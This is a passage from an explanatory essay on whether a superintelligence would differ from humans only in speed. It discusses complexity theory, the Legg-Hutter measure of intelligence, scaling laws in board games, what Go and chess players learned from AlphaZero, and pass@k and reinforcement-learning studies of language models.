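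Aaronson uses the table of replies against people who say that no computer could ever pass for a human in conversation. The table also weakens Deutsch's argument from hardware. With unlimited time and memory, even a list of replies can match any mind, so it means very little that humans could match a superintelligence under the same conditions.

Many philosophers would deny that the table understands anything, since it is just a giant list. Aaronson describes how they could view a compact program with the same conversational skill differently. They could argue that, to explain how it manages with so little time and memory, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds this idea very interesting but doesn't commit himself to it. If it is right, efficiency is part of what separates understanding from merely carrying out steps, and a mind that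 solves hard problems in far fewer steps may differ from ours in more than speed.

A person who works through the machine's own program by hand is slower by a fixed factor, however large, so the complexity objection doesn't refute the hand simulation. The one likely exception is a quantum computer, which uses quantum effects to take shortcuts on certain problems. A person could still simulate it, but in some cases, as far as anyone knows, only with exponentially more steps. If a superintelligence relied on a quantum computer, its advantage over people could grow with the size of the problem, even if they had its program.

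For ordinary machines, exponential differences arise when people have to find their own method. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel considered how to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. People could always try every string up to that length, but as Aaronson notes, the universe would run down long before a computer had checked 2^1000 candidates. Gödel asked whether a far quicker method might exist. If one did, he wrote, machines could take over almost all of the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

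Gödel anticipated what computer scientists now call the P versus NP problem, which is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Aaronson wrote that essentially all complexity theorists assume the answer is no. If they are right, a superintelligence on an ordinary computer would, like people, have no method that solves all such problems quickly. Its advantage would have to come from problems with structure that it noticed and people did not.

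Aaronson gives an example in which humans are ahead of computer programs. If n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, some hole must get at least two. A child can see this for any n. A program that tries every arrangement of 11 pigeons in 10 holes has 100 billion cases to check, which takes under two minutes at a billion a second. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the same program would need about 66 billion years. Real puzzle-solving programs use better methods, but researchers have proved that large classes of them still need exponential time on the pigeon problem.

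A growing gap already exists, then, between people and some machines. The programs check cases millions of times faster than we do, but the speed doesn't help because they lack the one idea that makes checking unnecessary. Perhaps some problems that look hopeless to us have a similar idea behind them. As with the lock, we could use such an idea if a machine gave it to us, but the time we needed to find it ourselves might grow exponentially while the machine's did not.

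The argument from universality therefore does not refute the growing-gap claim. It weakens the out-of-reach claim where people can check an answer, because with unlimited time they would eventually come across the right one. The out-of-reach claim remains open for results that people could not recognise as correct. Aaronson also warns that theorists have had great difficulty proving that fast methods do not exist. Complexity theory shows that a growing gap between humans and a superintelligence is possible, but it will probably not show whether there is one.

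### The dragster and the bicycle

A forum essay from 2026 defends a view like Deutsch's without relying on the theory of computation. It argues that when researchers describe superintelligence, they list only better equipment: faster processing, more memory, and copies that share what they know. On this view, "super-equipped intelligence" would be a better name. A dragster is much faster than a bicycle, but both are wheeled transport and obey the same physics.

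The analogy works for comparing how quickly vehicles cover the same road, but it is less useful for comparing where they can go. Two things can work by the same principles and still differ in what they can reach. A rocket obeys the same physics as a bicycle, but no amount of pedalling will take a cyclist to the Moon. Sometimes speed alone makes the difference. Ignoring air resistance, an object launched from the Earth's surface at 11 kilometres a second falls back, while one launched at 11.3 escapes.

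Every program on a given computer uses the same small set of basic operations, yet one program may take a second to solve a problem that would take another longer than the lifetime of the universe. Even if a machine thinks with the same operations as we do, it may combine them into better methods.

The essay tries to rule this out by defining intelligence as the ability to resolve incoherence under constraint and counting exactly eight ways of doing so. On this account, a better mind could use the eight more skilfully but could not discover a ninth. The essay acknowledges that the count may be wrong. But even a complete list would not settle whether a superintelligence could achieve more than humans, just as sharing the same 26 letters does not mean that English writers differ only in speed.

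The essay's better argument is that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner given enough time, and that a result nobody else could follow even in principle would be noise rather than intelligence. The first claim is plausible when the expert and the learner are both human, since they have the same kind of brain, but whether it extends to a superintelligence is the point in dispute. A result that nobody else could follow also need not be noise, because people can verify some results without understanding them. A person can check a long formal proof line by line without seeing why it works, and can test an engine design by building the engine and running it.

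If a superintelligence could explain all its results to us, that would refute the out-of-reach claim only for people who had the machine as a teacher. Most students can follow a proof of a great theorem after a few years of study, but very few would have discovered it, and mathematicians may have needed centuries to find it. The essay even grants that greater scale might let machines search spaces of solutions that biological minds could never get through. The growing-gap claim is therefore not refuted for people working without the machine.

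## Board games, where play has an upper limit

In a game like chess, unlike in science, "the best possible play" has an exact meaning. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, chance plays no part, and both players see the whole board. Hutter uses such games to ask what happens when an intelligence approaches a limit.

### Perfect play in tic-tac-toe and chess

Anyone can learn in an afternoon to play tic-tac-toe perfectly and never lose. A superintelligence could not play better than that, so it would differ from a practised child only in how quickly it moved.

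Chess also has a perfect strategy. A player could follow every possible line to the end of the game, mark each final position as a win, draw or loss, then work backwards, assuming both sides always choose their best move. This procedure, called minimax, takes no talent for chess, but no computer could finish it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Real players can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it, so it is possible to play better than both the best humans and the best machines.

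Minimax also limits what we can learn from board games. People with unlimited time and paper could carry it out by hand, so the out-of-reach claim is false for any finite game. On a board of fixed size, even the growing-gap claim is false, because the number of positions is finite and one enormous k is enough for all of them. But we can still use games to study how large k is, how it changes as the board grows, and whether longer thought can replace better judgement.

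### A maximum for intelligence in general

Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, extended the idea of perfect play from one game to every task a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for an agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

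- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

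The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth. This weighting favors simple explanations, as most people do when they continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

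IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns reward in only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that keeps statistics on which actions have earned reward would score higher.

AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, has the highest possible score because it maximises the quantity the formula measures. It initially treats every environment in E as possible, with the same weights as in the formula. It updates those weights after each observation, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI need not do best in every environment. If someone keeps offering an agent banknotes and the thirteenth is a deadly trap, a sensible agent will have learned to accept them by then and will die, while a foolish agent that refuses will survive.

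Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires knowing which shorter programs ever finish running, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this problem among the measure's main limitations. Even if K were known, weighing every possible future would take far too much computation. Real machines can therefore only approach the maximum, as in chess.

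Υ measures the quality of an agent's decisions, because its formula doesn't include the time they take. The environment waits for each action, so running an agent a million times faster changes its score only if the extra thinking leads to different choices.

But Υ is a poor guide to what a machine can achieve. A single problem that takes 1,000 bits to describe can change the score by at most 2^(−1000), so a machine could solve a problem that people never would and still score almost the same as they do. Hutter similarly notes that in competition a tiny difference in score might decide who survives, just as a split second can decide a race.

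No one knows where humans stand on the scale. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would do much better than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. Hutter later considered the opposite possibility, that people are close to the maximum, though he doubts it. One argument he gives for it is that behaviour that looked irrational often turns out to be rational once someone identifies the right goal. If people are close to the maximum, even a machine with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensible.

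The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the language can be chosen so that any given agent's score depends almost entirely on a single environment. In a language where chess took one bit to describe and everything else took thousands, Deep Blue would outrank every human. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple languages, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. The formula defines a maximum precisely but doesn't measure how much room there is below it.

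### How strength grows with computation

Hutter's analysis of speed explains why games are useful for measuring that room. Speeding up an agent's surroundings has the same effect as slowing the agent down. The agent receives more information before each action but has less time to think about each piece of it. Someone with very slow colleagues, for example, would get more done if those colleagues sped up. Thinking time and information therefore change together in most of life, but in chess or Go the board already shows everything, so extra time gives a player more thought and no new information.

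*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength depends on computation in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of pieces. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes using the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself. In this method, a network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses this to look ahead. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could measure how far each network was from the maximum possible strength.

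Jones measured strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points until play was perfect. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9-by-9 board, reaching perfect play took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, 11 by 11 would take about six days, and 19 by 19, the size of a Go board, about 97,000 years.

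The two-in-three figure matches a very simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws then wins two-thirds of the time. This suggests that a stronger Hex player may just have sampled more strategies, though Jones thinks the match could be a coincidence. He also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have indicated that a network had learned some key insight, and found none, which also suggests that strength in Hex depends on the quantity of computation.

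Computation can also be used to look ahead during play. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. A well-trained network that looks at a single position can therefore play as well as a less trained one that looks at hundreds. But he varied the search only between 1 and 512 positions, equivalent to about a 200-fold difference in training, and the gain from more search levelled off for any given network. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to Jones's search data and found that the curve accurately predicted strength at larger amounts of search.

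In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grew similarly with computation in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that the pattern is a power law. With Jones's figures, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' computation raised to the power 1.25. Neumann and Gros also calculated that AlphaZero and its Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, would have been stronger for the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. They cautioned that their law might not hold for chess and Go. If it does, even these programs were well below what the same method could achieve.

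Raw speed is still not enough. Genewein and colleagues note that giving brute-force search more computation fails even in chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. Hex shows how large the difference can be. Each point on the board is empty or holds one player's piece or the other's, so going from 9 by 9 to 10 by 10 multiplies the number of conceivable arrangements by about 1.2 billion, while the trained network's computation grew only sevenfold. Someone who had to go through every arrangement would fall further behind the network with each increase in board size. The growing-gap claim is therefore true of these two methods, as it is of the lock. Human players are somewhere between the two, because they use judgement instead of trying everything.

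### People with days to think

If engines were ahead only in speed, people given days per move should be able to match an engine given seconds. There seems to be no clean test of this. Correspondence chess gives players days per move, but many use engines, and Kasparov's 1999 game against the world set a crowd against a person rather than an engine.

A rough calculation shows what such a test would need to find. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human Go player has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With a gap of 1,285 points, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. The thinking time a person would need to close the gap depends on how many points they gain from each doubling. The table starts from one minute per move.

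| Gain per doubling of time | Extra time needed | Time per move |
|---|---|---|
| 128 points | 1,000 times | 18 hours |
| 60 points | 3 million times | 5 years |
| 30 points | 8 trillion times | 15 million years |

The first row uses the rate that Jones's results imply for search in Hex, and the other two rows are only for comparison. Nobody has measured the human rate over such long periods. Days per move would be enough only if people gained about as much from extra time as a Hex program does. The gain from extra time probably shrinks, as it did in Hex, because a player who has already examined the sensible moves learns less from another hour. If the gain shrinks fast enough, the total will never reach 1,285 points, and the player would have to change methods, in the worst case to minimax by hand.

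### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the world champion Lee Sedol at Go. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators and turned out to be exceptionally strong. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human making the same move at 1 in 10,000.

That figure is low because professionals had learned to see AlphaGo's move as bad. A beginner placing stones at random would have chosen it much more often, about once in 325 tries, because 36 stones were already on the board and about 325 points were empty. The hard part was recognising that the move was good, and playing more games in the usual way would not have helped much with that.

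Human opinion can also stop players from exploring a move. Beheim describes an eighth move that became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. He may have been right, but a community that learns this way will explore less than its number of players suggests. This limit comes from how people organise their learning, and they could remove it without becoming more intelligent.

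After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". That version then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. The score implies a gap of about 360 Elo points, so the program that beat Ke Jie was still far from perfect.

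### What Go professionals learned from the machines

Researchers can measure the quality of a human move by using a superhuman program to estimate how much the move changes the player's chance of winning. *Computers and chess masters* describes several such studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of decisions in Go was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and, in under two years, settled about two points above where it started. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

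Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment to test whether the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. In 2023 Shin and colleagues reported that more novel play was associated with better decisions after the new programs arrived. This suggests that players were finding good moves nobody had tried before.

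Beheim's results make the change look smaller. He studied 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018 but was soon as stable as before. He found no new families of openings, even when he compared the first 50 moves. Japanese professionals had changed opening play far more in the 1930s, without machines. But his method would miss better decisions later in the game, so his results don't contradict Shin's findings.

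There is also evidence that people were already moving towards the machines' style of play. When researchers replayed 300 years of human games, the players' moves increasingly matched those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and the match rate rose steeply after 2017. The long trend suggests that people would have found more of these moves eventually. But if quality had almost stopped improving by 2017, finding the rest might have taken them a very long time.

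### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn chess ideas that only AlphaZero had. The paper distinguishes three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. The study concerns the last two.

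The researchers first compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with the ones it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept. They then tried to teach each candidate to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it example positions with the stronger version's moves. They discarded candidates that the weaker version already knew, which removed 97.6 percent of them. They then compared the remaining candidates with grandmasters' games and discarded 27.1 percent of those as insufficiently new.

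Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They worked through one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
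| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The success rate rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moves a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's new position weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. Grandmasters know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but not how to combine the two in this way. One grandmaster described an idea from the same concept as useful but "not natural".

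Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Four people are a very small sample, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied strange moves from unrelated positions would have helped to separate this effect from learning AlphaZero's specific ideas.

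### Why nobody had found these ideas

The grandmasters could use at least some of the ideas after seeing a few examples, so those ideas were not beyond human understanding. But the study was unlikely to find ideas that people can't understand, because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to a neural network from examples. People may still be unable to learn a few of those concepts. That might explain why no grandmaster improved on five of them, though with four puzzles per concept, this could easily be chance.

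The remaining question is whether people would have found the ideas without the machine. The weaker version of AlphaZero would have found them alone, because the stronger version that taught it is the same program after more training. Teaching only saved it time, since it learned from a small set of examples what would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play.

Nobody knows where human players' own training would have led. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the program had developed many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. If people and machines arrive at so many of the same ideas separately, people might have reached the machines' other ideas in time. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that human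 concepts could be detected with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain better ideas than ours, or just the same ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

People missed these ideas for centuries, which is some evidence of depth, but the strength of that evidence depends on how they were searching. A player who rejects every queen sacrifice that breaks the usual principles will not find AlphaZero's plan, however long they play. More time would have helped only if someone had questioned the principles, as the Japanese professionals did in the 1930s. Chess and Go players do this occasionally, so the claim that they would never have found the ideas is too strong. The growing-gap claim fits better if ideas that break more of the usual principles take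 people disproportionately longer to find. Thirteen concepts are too few to show such a trend, and the experiment would be hard to repeat with Go professionals now that nearly all of them study with the machines.

Learning the ideas has also not made people competitive. Go professionals improved by about two percentage points and then levelled off, still far below the programs they learned from. They may calculate too slowly to use what they have learned, or there may be many more ideas that nobody has extracted. A long match in which professionals had days per move but no engines, and a program had only seconds, would help to distinguish these explanations.

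## Many attempts by a weaker AI model against one by a stronger

Researchers have given a weaker language model thousands of attempts at a problem and compared it with a stronger model that gets one. A similar experiment in chess would give grandmasters days to think and an engine seconds, but nobody seems to have run it. If the weaker model can always match the stronger one given enough attempts, the stronger model may only be more efficient.

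### The chance of at least one success

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

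If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt is one in a billion, it takes about 700 million attempts to get an even chance. If the chance per attempt is exactly 0, more attempts don't help.

So whenever p is above zero, the weaker model will eventually succeed. This is a very weak standard, because random typing would also eventually produce every proof. With 30 symbols, there are about 10^1,477 possible texts of 1,000 characters. A billion computers each typing a billion such texts a second would have produced fewer than 10^36 since the universe began.

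Language models meet the weak standard almost automatically. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, point out that a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. Some common settings discard the least likely tokens, which can make p exactly 0, but those settings can be changed. The out-of-reach claim is therefore trivially false of these models, and the useful question is how many attempts they need.

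Growth in computing power also makes more attempts possible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more and better chips with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If all of that growth went into extra attempts, then in ten years a model could make ten billion attempts for every one it can make today. That would be plenty for a problem where p is one in a billion. But the length of text the random typist could be expected to produce correctly would grow by only about one character every 18 months.

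### Thousands of attempts at mathematics and programming

Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several sets of mathematics and programming tasks. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixing faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
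| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

With 250 attempts, a weaker model fixed more of the software faults than the best system of the time, which fixed 43 percent in one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one by the stronger GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price. The Pythia result in mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because only the final answer had to be right and a tiny model may often have guessed it.

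Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts. For models from the same family, the curves had nearly the same shape but started at different points. A constant shift on a logarithmic scale means multiplication by a constant, so the smaller model needed roughly a fixed multiple of the larger one's attempts to reach any given level of coverage. The only-speed claim predicts this pattern. However, two models with equal coverage may not have solved the same problems.

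The programming contests show the opposite pattern. The largest Pythia model solved nothing in 10,000 attempts, even though it has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and Gemma-2B has only about 2 billion. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code, in which case extra attempts did not make up for the missing knowledge.

### Why the last problems take so many attempts

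On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is a half, the chance that all fail drops below one in a thousand after ten attempts. Across a set of problems, the unsolved share shrinks much more slowly, often as a power law, k^(−b). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this slower decline to a small fraction of problems with extremely small p. The model soon solves the easier problems, and the hardest ones then determine how fast the unsolved share shrinks.

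For example, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1). After 99 attempts, 1 percent of the problems remain unsolved, and after 999 attempts, 0.1 percent. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law appears when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), and, under mild conditions, only then. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share.

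A simple model shows how the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver can grow as problems get harder. Suppose a solution has n steps and one wrong step ruins it. The weaker solver gets each step right half the time, and the stronger one nine times in ten. The table gives the average number of attempts each needs.

| Steps | Weaker solver | Stronger solver | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | about 3 | about 360 |
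| 20 | about 1 million | about 8 | about 130,000 |
| 50 | about 1 million billion | about 190 | about 6 trillion |

The stronger solver is less than twice as reliable at each step, but as problems get longer, no fixed multiple of its attempts is enough for the weaker solver to keep up, so the growing-gap claim is true of this pair. Real models can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so their results should depend less sharply on length. But a test on problems of similar difficulty could easily show a constant ratio between the attempts each model needs and miss the growth.

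### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have also compared models with earlier versions of themselves. A base model has only learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems that a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The trained model does better on its first attempt. It may have gained a new ability, or it may just need fewer attempts to find answers the base model would eventually have found.

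Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model trained with reinforcement learning mostly needs fewer attempts than its base model to solve a problem. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them.

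In one experiment, 450 training steps on Omni-MATH problems raised the share of those problems a model solved in a single attempt from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did increase the share of problems solved at least once, much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's examples.

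Training can make a model less likely to solve some problems even while it raises the average success rate. Suppose a base model chooses between two strategies with equal probability on each attempt. Strategy A solves 70 of 100 problems, and strategy B solves the other 30. One attempt succeeds half the time, and ten attempts succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Because A solves more problems, training might lead the model to choose it nine times in ten. One attempt then succeeds 66 percent of the time, but ten attempts succeed only about 90 percent of the time because the model rarely tries B.

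*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) generalises this example. If each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, every improvement in pass@1 makes the model worse at some problem. But the theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it leaves open whether training ever produces a new one.

### Lucky answers and longer training

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right answer to a given problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up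 to 1,024. It showed little advantage on two easier sets and none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Luck does not explain all of Yue's results. Wen and colleagues relied mainly on a smaller AI model to judge the reasoning, while Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves. They were able to judge the base model's reasoning on six hard AIME problems it had answered correctly, and they found at least one valid solution for five of them. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess would hardly ever pass all the tests.

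Another objection is that the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the argument that most runs stopped after a few hundred steps, before the model could explore enough to find anything new. According to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), researchers who trained models for longer reported success on tasks that the base model failed even with many attempts. But in Yue's experiment, pass@256 kept falling as training continued, so more of the same training is not always enough.

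Whether training expands what a model can solve also depends on the type of problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that it did for logic puzzles, which the models had probably seen little of before. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at pass@128 only when earlier training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Earlier training often covers standard mathematics problems heavily, which could explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain.

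### The evidence from 2026

Later experiments suggest that training enables a model to solve some new problems but makes it unable to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during ordinary training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

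Chen and colleagues put this down to training on problems the model can already solve. Training typically uses eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1/8, so pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is already almost 1. More training on such problems can't raise pass@256 much, but it narrows the range of methods the model tries. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder test sets.

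A model's ability to learn from such problems is surprising because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, they provide no successful reasoning to reinforce. Chen's method makes the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for other attempts. A refined version raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, but that is only three more problems out of 30, and the gains on three larger test sets were at most 0.4 points.

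None of these results shows that p was ever zero. If p is one in a thousand, all 256 attempts will fail 77 percent of the time. When a problem "became solvable", training may therefore have made a rare success common.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, studied how much depends on such rare successes. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but they failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems that combined the two.

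Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero, while the third reached a 48 percent success rate. Before this training, the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 20,000 attempts, so training made success thousands of times more likely. In another version, Qu first gave the models 100 worked examples of combined operations, and all three then improved greatly with reinforcement learning. For one model, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) rose from 18 to 48 percent, so the gain was not limited to first attempts.

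Most of the gain can still come from needing fewer attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that one model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. On harder puzzles, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that training brought out correct moves that had been absent, but also reinforced wrong ones. The trained model still had trouble with solutions of more than five moves.

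Yue's conclusion therefore holds for many standard problems, but not in general. For problems the base model solves fairly often, training acts like a speedup. For harder ones, it can replace thousands of attempts with one or two, and nobody has measured how that ratio changes as difficulty increases. Nearly all of this research used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

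### Recognising a correct answer

Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. Brown and colleagues tested what happens without a reliable checker. When they increased the number of attempts at mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that a Llama 3 model solved at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. When they chose one answer per problem, either by taking the most common one or by using another AI model to score the attempts, the largest increase in the share answered correctly was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

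Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and more attempts make that failure more certain. If 1 percent of attempts give the right answer and 30 percent give the same wrong one, 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 correct answers and 3,000 identical wrong ones.

Programs that check formal proofs avoid this problem, and software tests partly avoid it, but Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3 percent of the software faults could give different results for the same solution. In one set of school mathematics problems, a larger Llama model solved all but one problem at least once in 10,000 attempts at each, and the official answer to the remaining problem was wrong.

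The rarer a correct answer is, the more reliable the checker has to be. Suppose one attempt in a million is correct and the checker accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. It will then accept about a thousand wrong answers for every correct one. A weaker solver that makes many attempts therefore has to be good at checking answers or have a tool that can check them. Such tools exist for checking formal proofs and whether a machine works, but not for most questions in philosophy. In some cases, interactive proofs let a weak checker test claims from a much stronger solver.

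A checker helps far more if it can judge each step rather than only the finished solution. In the example with n steps, the weaker solver could then repeat each step until it was right, which would take two tries on average. A 50-step solution would take it about 100 tries instead of a million billion complete attempts. The stronger solver would need about 56 tries, so the ratio would be 1.8 however long the solution was. As with the lock, feedback on each part stops the stronger solver's advantage from growing with the number of parts. How far a superintelligence could get ahead of people may depend on how often hard problems give such feedback.

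### People learn between attempts

The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts are independent and that p never changes. Brown and colleagues kept the attempts separate, so the model began each one without knowing what had failed before. People remember their failures and can share what they learn.

Memory alone doesn't help much. If one of N possible answers is right, someone who guesses at random needs N attempts on average, while someone who never repeats a guess needs about half as many. Learning makes a large difference only when a failure reveals something about the answers not yet tried. If the chance of success per attempt starts at one in a billion and doubles after every failure, success is likely within about 30 attempts, instead of the 700 million needed if the chance stays constant.

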